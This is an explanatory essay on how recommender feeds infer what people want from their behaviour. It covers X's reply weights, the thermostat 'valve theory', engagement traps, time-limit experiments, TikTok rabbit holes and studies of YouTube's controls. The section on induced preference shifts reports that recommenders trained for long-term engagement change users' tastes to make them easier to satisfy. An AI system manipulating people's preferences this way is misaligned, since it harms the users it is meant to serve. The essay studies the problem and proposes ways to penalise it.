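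The feed leaned weakly against its users' values, mainly those of Democrats. The amplification figures appear to be averages for the whole sample, so there may be a simpler explanation than X misjudging millions of users individually. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. If it did so for everybody, the feed would suit some users better than others, even if X had learned nothing false about any of them.

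Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. Replies matched much less well, with a correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies were only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, but X's published 2023 weights counted a predicted reply as much as 27 times a predicted like. If the other 93.2 percent were all likes, replies would still supply about two-thirds of the points:

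(6.8 × 27) ÷ (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) = 0.66

A user who argues with posts they dislike could therefore teach the algorithm to find more of them. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 percent) were replies. They also say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally.

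In the study described in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, most engagement went to posts that fitted people's values. The article therefore overstates the result when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher, is more careful when he says in the same article that people engage with posts sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, but platforms "misinterpret it all as a kind of desire for more".

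### How X has changed its ranking

The formula behind both studies is now out of date. The 2023 version predicted ten kinds of engagement, and its weights were already changing. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites an early reading of the weights in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. That is twice the figure that Epstein and colleagues use, which may be because X updated the file soon after publishing it.

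In January 2026, X published a new system built on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X as saying it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". People still set the weights on the predicted actions, but the model learns to predict which posts will provoke them. Leibniz-HBI argues that this has moved any political bias out of the readable code and into the trained model. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release was of little use for understanding the feed.

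X then tried to reduce the effect of angry replies on its feed. After the study by Epstein and colleagues appeared in August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had known that such replies were causing people to see more of the same. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that in July X gave the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post", and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The article includes no data to support that figure. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that, also in July, X began to favour replies from people a user follows when ranking the replies under a post.

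The code X published in August shows a smaller boost than Bier described. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 5. For an original post by someone the user follows who follows them back, X added 15 to the reply weight, making it 20, which is four times the normal weight rather than fifteen times.

Suppose a stranger's provocative post has a 3 percent chance of a reply and a friend's holiday photograph has a 1 percent chance (the numbers are invented). Without the bonus, replies add 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 to the stranger's score and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to the friend's. With the bonus, replies add 0.20 to the friend's score, which is more than the stranger's 0.15. But if the friend posts a political rant with a 3 percent chance of a reply, replies add 0.60. The bonus makes it more likely that a reply is part of a friendly conversation,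 but it doesn't distinguish a friendly reply from an angry one.

In October, Musk announced two further changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's thread about the December code, reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while a like was worth 0.708. X had also begun to label posts that seem designed to attract replies, and says that predicted replies to a labelled post don't count towards its ranking. Mick thinks this is probably in effect, but the public code doesn't include the final switch.

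## Why behaviour does not settle what people want

A reply to an infuriating post may come from someone who enjoys arguing or from someone who wishes they had scrolled past. An accurate count of replies on X does not distinguish between the two. Better data would not fix this, because people sometimes misunderstand how to get what they want, and often want one thing in the moment and another when they think about it.

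### One dial setting, several explanations

Someone comes home to a cold house and turns the thermostat to 75°F. They may want the house at 75, or they may want it at 70 and believe that a higher setting heats it faster. With a furnace that runs at one speed, this belief is wrong, because the air takes just as long to reach 70 at either setting.

The belief seems to be common. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about home heating and called it the "valve theory", because it treats the dial like a tap that controls the flow of heat. The rival "feedback theory" holds that the thermostat switches the furnace on and off to keep a steady temperature. One man, Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. When he was cold, he might turn it up high and later turn it down. But he felt this was "sinful", so he sometimes set the dial to the final temperature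 and put up with the cold until the house warmed up. On those days, his thermostat would have recorded the same settings as the thermostat of someone who understood how it worked.

Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but the evidence is thin. Of 12 people interviewed in detail, two described the whole theory and at least three described part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62 percent of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house sooner. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 percent would have turned the thermostat up too high, depending on what the researchers had asked them first.

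Kempton also had automatic records from houses in New Jersey. In one house, somebody changed the thermostat setting at least once an hour whenever anyone seemed to be awake, and over two years the settings ranged from 61°F to 85°F. Kempton suspected that the occupants were following the valve theory, but noted that a family argument about the temperature could produce the same record.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function, R, is what the person wants, written as a score for every action in every situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's skills, false beliefs and bad habits. The result is a policy, π, which lists what the person would do in every situation.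 An explanation of someone's behaviour fits if

p(R) = π

Their first theorem shows that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. Observing the behaviour therefore cannot rule out any set of wants. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

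All of these explanations fit the dial:

| What the person wants | How they choose | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| A house at 75°F | They understand the thermostat | 75°F |
| A house at 70°F | They think a higher setting heats faster | 75°F |
| Nothing in particular | They always turn the dial to 75°F | 75°F |
| To turn the dial to 75°F, for its own sake | They always do what they most want | 75°F |
| Not to turn the dial to 75°F | They always do what they least want | 75°F |

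The last three are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, and the programs for the absurd explanations are very short. The fourth, for example, needs only the record of what the person does and an instruction to award a point for doing it. A realistic explanation also has to specify what the person believes about furnaces and how strongly that affects them.

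Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants exactly the reverse and chooses in exactly the reverse way. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. A thermostat that adopted the opposite explanation would predict its owner's behaviour just as well, but if it tried to help, it would make the house as uncomfortable as possible.

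These proofs depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite.

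### Why guessing often works anyway

To choose between the explanations, an observer has to make assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Suppose the person turns the dial down from 75°F to 70°F after an hour. Their wishes may have changed during that hour, although most people would conclude that they wanted 70 from the start. Kempton points out that someone who comes in from the cold doesn't feel warm as soon as the air reaches its normal temperature, because their clothes and skin are still cold, and so are the walls and furniture. They may be more comfortable at 75 for a while. If so, a person who holds the valve theory is right to set the dial to 75, even though they are wrong about how the thermostat works.

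An assumption about how common a mistake is can also help software infer what people want. Suppose 100 people come home to cold houses (the numbers are invented). Eighty want 70°F and 20 want 75°F. All 20 in the second group set the dial to 75°F, but so do 35 percent of the first group, or 28 people, because they hold the valve theory (that a higher setting heats the house faster). Software that assumes everybody understands their heating will conclude that all 48 want 75°F, and will be wrong about 28 of them.

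Dial records alone could not reveal the 35 percent, however many were collected. Kempton learned about the valve theory by asking people, and even that requires assuming that they described their beliefs fairly honestly.

Many systems that infer goals from behaviour assume that people usually choose the best option and otherwise err at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations. But someone who believes that a higher thermostat setting heats a room faster may turn the dial too high every cold evening, and the software will count each repetition as more evidence that they want a hotter room.

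People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and their judgments often agree. When a neighbour locks himself out, people assume he did it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Designers can build some of the same assumptions into a product, often without noticing. For example, Nest's patented method merges settings made close together, so it would store only 70 if the person turned the dial down after 20 minutes, but both settings if they waited 45 minutes.

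Predicting what people will do also doesn't require knowing what they want. A thermostat that sets itself to 75 at six every evening does what its owner would have done. But if it is designed to improve on this routine, for instance by heating the house before the owner gets home, an owner who would have set it to 75 but wanted 70 comes home to a house that is too warm.

### A host who keeps refilling the bowl

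Someone who understands a product perfectly can still use it in a way they don't want. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest likes chips and refills the bowl. The guest eats the second bowl too, while hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

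Their mathematical model applies this to a feed. Each user has two ways of deciding. "System 1" is quick and impulsive, and "system 2" thinks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to system 1.
- q, or "span", is the chance after each item that system 2 is still interested in more.
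- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but the user keeps going until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W and gives nothing in return. So on average:

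session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2, and a company tries two changes to its video feed. One makes the videos hold people's interest longer, and the other makes them harder to stop watching.

| Feed | p | q | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
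|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

In both cases, the company sees sessions grow from six videos to nine. But the first change almost doubles the user's benefit, while the second cuts it by three-quarters. The second case is an engagement trap, in which a product gets people to use it more even though, on reflection, they want to use it less or differently.

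If the company keeps increasing p, sessions get longer until they reach ten videos, at a p of about 0.83, where the user gets no net benefit. If p rises any further, the user stops opening the app, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce they are deleting their account after being among the platform's heaviest users.

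They also prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the one that benefits the user most, it must be more moreish, hold system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item, or both. The second case can happen even to someone with no impulsive side, for example when a feed offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because a funnier video may be both harder to resist and more worth watching. For example, if q stays at 0.8 and v = 2 + 0.8p, the user watches five videos and gains 5 when p is 0, watches six and gains 6 when p is 0.5, and watches nine but gains only 4.2 when p is 0.8. The best feed for this user is somewhat moreish, but a company that looks only at session length will make it too moreish.

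Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to benefit its users. It still makes the feed worse, because it can see how long people stay but not how much they gain. The researchers point out that if an altruistic outsider wrote a browser plug-in to reorder the feed for the user's good, and had only the user's activity to go on, the plug-in would also favour whatever kept people watching. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to remove the error.

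A benevolent company can't use session length alone to learn what people want, but it could ask them how they felt after a session and check whether their satisfaction rose or fell as sessions got longer. It could also watch whether people came back, since system 2 makes that decision in the model.

Lerman suggests that better prediction could make things worse. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so an algorithm that learns to predict behaviour will learn mostly about those reactions. This is plausible, but Lerman argues for it rather than measuring it.

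The model is also theoretical. It assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, and it does not establish how large p is on any actual platform.

### Limits that people set for themselves

If people use social media more than they would choose in advance, many of them should welcome a tool that stops them later. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

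The researchers let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app. Any change took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it. They therefore had to decide about tomorrow's use without tomorrow's feed in front of them, so their limits reflect system 2 preferences about as directly as a field experiment can measure them.

Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, compared with people without the tool. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

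The researchers separately offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a drop of 39 percent. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less now apparently makes it easier to use them less later, so overuse can also lead to more overuse.

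Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 22 minutes, which was measured, this figure is an extrapolation that depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade, though most of the alternatives they tried gave a larger number.

Other economists have found that people sometimes accept such tools to please the experimenter, or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who used them also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down. An earlier, smaller experiment by Hoong also found signs of substantial self-control problems. But the surveys by Allcott and colleagues walked participants through setting limits to match their ideal use, and the researchers expect that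 offering the tool alone would have had less effect.

In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song return to the experiment and emphasise how much people differ. About 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. According to their model, self-control problems add less than ten minutes to daily phone use for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They also warn that today's figures may be different because short videos have become much more popular since 2020.

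People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users a total of about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the value that users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. On these figures, the average user is like the viewer in the third row of the table, who watches too much but still gains something.

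The benefits of cutting down were also modest. The group that received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. In another trial, people who left Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on a similar index. In a separate trial, people who left Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved by about 0.05.

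The experiment supports the premise of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that many people use these apps more than they would choose in advance. It doesn't test the rest of the model. The researchers did not change anyone's feed, so they can't say how much of the overuse came from companies optimising for session length.

### Users who would pay to close the app for everyone

People may also use an app because everyone else is on it, even though they would rather not have it. In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under three conditions (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). The researchers might later make a student a random offer and hold them to the price they had given, so the answers could have real consequences.

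| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if the researchers also pay other participants at their college to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

Users want $55 to give up TikTok while others stay on it, so by the usual measure it benefits them. In answer to the third question, however, the average user would pay $24 for a campus where nobody uses TikTok. If that campus is set at zero, using TikTok along with everybody else is worth −$24, and leaving alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. A sensible student therefore stays. That choice shows that the student prefers staying to leaving alone, but not how either compares with a campus without TikTok.

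Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". Unlike the guest with the chips, these students may not be acting on impulse. Someone with perfect self-control would still open the app, and a time limit wouldn't help. So return visits are also poor evidence that people are glad an app exists, even if system 2 makes every decision to come back.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, gives more detail about why people stay. Among users who would rather have the app switched off for everyone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40 percent of TikTok users and 76 percent of Instagram users. The apps also affected students who didn't use them. Of these students, 83 percent would pay to have TikTok switched off on campus, and 56 percent would pay to have Instagram switched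 off.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users. Participants had reason to doubt that a mass departure would happen, since the researchers said they would go ahead only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a college. Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely placed a lower value on the app's existence, so these doubts probably made the effect look smaller than it is.

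A more serious problem is that only 57 percent of people who started the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to join the part about leaving. People who refuse even to consider leaving an app may well value it more than those who agree to.

Answers to a simpler question don't match the payments very well. When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes. The share willing to pay for a shutdown was higher than this among TikTok users and lower among Instagram users. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are highly correlated for individuals. Still, the payments were for a four-week shutdown on a campus, while the simpler question was about the whole world, and the choice of question clearly affects the result.

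As a check, the team repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps. Participants clearly valued the existence of these apps, and only 5 percent would have preferred a world without them. This makes it unlikely that the method produces negative values regardless of the app. The check does less to rule out another explanation, that students disapprove of how much time other people spend on social media, because hardly anyone disapproves of other people using maps.

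*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School that also concludes people stay because leaving is worse, not because they are addicted. The article's TikTok amounts, $59 and $28, come from an early draft of the student study.

### Whose judgment should count

Companies should still consider what people do, because what people say they want can also be unreliable. Someone who says in a survey that they want to spend less time on their phone may be giving the answer they think a sensible person would give. Kleinberg and colleagues use documentaries as an example of what people feel they "should" watch, and action films of what they "want" to watch. Someone who puts a documentary on their list and then watches action films for a month may lack self-control, or they may like action films and enjoy thinking of themselves as a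 person who watches documentaries.

People's statements about their own values also change easily. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed the answers. In another experiment, some participants changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that what people want on reflection matters. The paper builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, the things people spontaneously want, and second-order desires, which concern what they want to want. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. Her years of going to work every day are evidence that she wants to be a lawyer. On Brown's account, she is failing to be herself, and a feed that learns from clicks can similarly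 keep its users from being themselves by giving them more of what they wish they didn't want.

Brown accepts that this view of the self is aspirational, because it identifies people with desires that may never control what they do. Such aspirations can still be sincere, and people do sometimes act on them, as when they quit smoking or change careers. But Brown also accepts that people form some preferences only when somebody asks about them. Whoever writes the question therefore has some influence over the answer. The lawyer, for example, might start wanting to paint after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

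Brown thinks recommendations can do good as well as harm. An unexpected one can lead people to ask themselves who they are, much as advice from a friend can. For this to work, users must be able to see why a system recommended something and change what it does. Otherwise they may draw false conclusions about themselves from the system's mistakes.

One way to test whether a stated wish is sincere is to see whether people will give something up for it. Most people who had the time-limit tool gave up some phone use for weeks, which is harder to dismiss than a survey answer. But $4.20 for three weeks is only 20 cents a day. Someone who trusts behaviour more than words could fairly reply that people complain a lot about their phones but will pay very little to change.

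A company that decides an hour of videos was a lapse also risks paternalism, because it replaces the user's judgment with its own. It would do this to the 42 percent of participants who didn't want to change their use as well as to those who did. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because behaviour can't prove that a choice was or wasn't a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues make a normative assumption when they side with system 2, although many people would share it.

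Partly for this reason, Allcott and colleagues favour tools that let people choose how much help they get. These tools mostly avoid the objection when the problem is a person's own self-control, but they don't help with a product market trap, because a student who quits TikTok while others stay on it ends up worse off. Shutting TikTok down for the whole campus would please the 60 percent of users who would pay for that, but it would take the app away from others who want to keep it.

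Even a thermostat could be paternalistic if it were designed to account for the valve theory. It could treat every setting of 75°F as a mistake and heat the house to 70°F instead. In the example with 100 people, this would give 28 of the 48 who chose 75°F the temperature they wanted. The other 20 understood the thermostat and wanted 75°F, so they would be too cold.

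## Feedback loops, and the controls meant to break them

A video feed picks what people can react to, then learns from their reactions. If it guesses someone's tastes wrong, its own choices can produce evidence that seems to confirm the guess, even if those tastes never change.

### How one extra view becomes a preference

Suppose someone likes gardening and cooking videos equally, and watches half of the videos they see on each topic. After they have watched five of each, a friend sends them another gardening video, and they watch it. Their feed shows 20 videos a day, 16 on the topic with more views so far and four on the other.

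| Day | Gardening videos watched so far | Cooking videos watched so far | Gardening's share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 67% |
| 2 | 22 | 9 | 71% |
| 5 | 46 | 15 | 75% |
| 10 | 86 | 25 | 77% |

The share keeps rising towards 80 percent because of one extra view. If the friend had sent a cooking video, the record would show an equally strong "preference" for cooking. A rule that divided the places in proportion to past views would keep gardening at about 55 percent on average, neither widening the lead nor bringing the record back to 50 percent.

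The company can spot the error if it also records what it showed. Each day the person watched eight of 16 gardening videos and two of four cooking videos, or half of each. But if the feed stops showing cooking videos, the company can't calculate a rate for them.

A loop like this can have three effects, which are easy to confuse:

- Missing data. The company doesn't know how the person would react to videos it never showed.
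- Narrower exposure. The person sees fewer cooking videos than they would like, whether or not the company knows it.
- A real change in taste. After weeks of gardening videos, the person may come to prefer them. The record is then accurate, but the feed helped to make it so.

Adding some randomly chosen videos helps with the first two. It can also reveal a change in taste, for example if the person now watches 70 percent of the gardening videos and 30 percent of the cooking ones. It can't show that the feed caused the change, because many people take up gardening in spring anyway. To show that, the company would have to know how the same person's tastes would have developed with a different feed.

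### Predicting how a feed will change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose making this comparison in a simulation before releasing a new recommender. An induced preference shift is a change that a recommender causes in what someone wants. The researchers are most concerned about recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement. Such training can favour recommendations that move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more videos cater to those tastes.

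The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate each person's changing tastes from those choices.
3. Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts a choice, updates its estimate of the person's tastes, and repeats.
4. Compare the resulting tastes with some that the designers consider safe.

Carroll and colleagues suggest two safe baselines for comparison: the person's original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the feed had chosen at random ("natural" shifts, in the paper's terms). The researchers then score the videos people chose by their tastes at the time, their original tastes and their "natural" tastes. A recommender trained on the sum of the three scores gains less from changing people's tastes.

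They tested this on simulated users:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement, but the videos users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Training on all three scores largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The paper calls that reduction slight, though it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

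Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would do better by changing people's tastes, which means it can't show how often real feeds do this. The method also has to assume how tastes lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this kind of assumption can't be derived from behaviour alone. A random feed is also an odd standard for how tastes naturally change. If a feed introduces someone to a hobby they go on to love, the method may count that as a suspicious shift. The researchers accept that it will penalise some harmless recommenders.

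### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos they get, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release as saying that when a user repeatedly watches or likes such videos, the system takes this as "positive signs of interest".

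*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials said one video from a trend such as "what I eat in a day" could seem harmless, but hundreds in a row could damage a vulnerable person's well-being. They had obtained internal company documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists.

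The Commission also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work. It said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. It also judged that dispersion, TikTok's term for its attempt to avoid showing many similar videos in a row, is ineffective. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026).

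TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The findings are not a final decision. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and if the Commission confirms the breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's annual worldwide revenue. (Earlier in 2026, the Commission issued separate preliminary findings on addictive design.)

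Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. But TikTok has published little evidence that its measures work. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates. To support its rating of the remaining risk, it cites removals of videos that broke the rules, although dispersion deals with videos that didn't. It also measures user controls by how many people adopted them, rather than by what happened to their feeds.

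TikTok could have better evidence than this. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10 percent of users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide. One case can't establish what part the videos played in his death, but comparing the whole group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repeated exposure.

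Giving explicit preferences more weight would help people who watch distressing videos but would reject them if asked. It would do less for someone who wants them, such as a teenager who presses "like" on video after video about weight loss, because the feed is already responding to that explicit feedback.

### Does "not interested" work on TikTok?

Outside researchers got a somewhat better result for TikTok's button. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. They trained each account to favour cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, later differences between their feeds could be attributed to what each account did next.

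For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested". Both reduced the topic's share of the feed, but marking usually worked better than skipping, even though it came after a long viewing.

Some of the accounts then stopped objecting and watched videos on the topic again. Many soon had feeds full of it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. This fits the Commission's complaint that the button's effect doesn't last, but the accounts had given TikTok a new reason to show the topic. The same viewing record could come from a person who had regained an interest in fitness or from one who had given in for one evening.

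TikTok also lets people filter out keywords and refresh the feed. The "not interested" button is hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

The largest public experiment on such controls took place on YouTube. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited volunteers to install an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022. The extension randomly assigned each participant to a group, which determined what the button sent to YouTube: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In a control group, the button sent nothing, and another group never saw the button.

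Mozilla measured the effect by pairing each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs and marked a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. For example, one person rejected a list of horror film endings and later got a list of horror film openings from the same channel. Mozilla then trained a model on these judgments and used it to assess the remaining pairs.

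Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These figures are reductions compared with the control group, where 39 percent of the hand-judged pairs were bad. Tubefilter (2022) mistakenly describes this as 39 percent of participants. But Mozilla had chosen most of the hand-judged pairs to cover a wide range of likely similarity, so bad ones were overrepresented. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* uses the model to estimate that the control group's true rate was about 2.3 percent. If the same reductions apply, blocking the channel would cut bad recommendations from 23 per 1,000 to about 13, and "not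 interested" would cut them to about 20.

YouTube sometimes kept recommending a channel after people asked it not to. The rejected channel supplied about 0.1 percent of their later recommendations, compared with about 0.4 percent in the control group. Some people may have watched the channel again, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

YouTube objected to the standard Mozilla had used. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because that could create echo chambers. In the same statement, quoted by 9to5Google, the company said Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work.

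YouTube has a point, because a press on "not interested" is ambiguous too. The person who rejected the horror list may dislike horror, or may have seen enough lists. Mozilla acknowledges that one press should not necessarily suppress a whole topic. But YouTube's defence is weaker for someone who does want to avoid a topic, because Mozilla found no other tools on YouTube for saying so.

### Why another test found an 88 percent reduction

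Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for the same button. In August 2022, their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating a single action up to 40 times. Pressing "not interested" reduced the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88 percent on average. Blocking channels reduced it by 49 percent, and most of what remained came from channels the account had not blocked.

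The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different uses of the button. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly on the same topic and watched nothing else. Mozilla's participants who used the button rejected an average of five videos each, on any subject, and kept watching YouTube as usual. The button apparently works for people who use it persistently and consistently, which most don't. Mozilla found that the controls had little effect on the recommendations beside a video that is already playing, less than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there.

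People also have to know that the button exists. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 percent of American adults who used YouTube did not know about it. Making feedback easier could help. Mozilla's participants sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos if they saw the extra button and 37 if they didn't. A few very active people made this comparison unreliable, but without them the difference was still about twofold and statistically significant.

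### When an interest ends

In December 2018, Gillian Brockell, a journalist at The Washington Post, published an open letter to technology companies after her son was stillborn. She accepted that they had known she was pregnant from her pregnancy hashtags and her clicks on ads for maternity clothes. But the baby ads continued even after she had searched for information about a baby that was not moving, gone silent on social media for days and then posted about her loss. When she marked the ads as not relevant, she wrote, the companies assumed that the baby had been born and showed her ads for nursing bras and strollers.

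Brockell couldn't see how the companies chose the ads, so her explanation for the stroller ads is a guess. Shops also advertise strollers to pregnant women. Rob Goldman, a Facebook executive, apologised and said a setting could hide parenting ads but still needed improvement.

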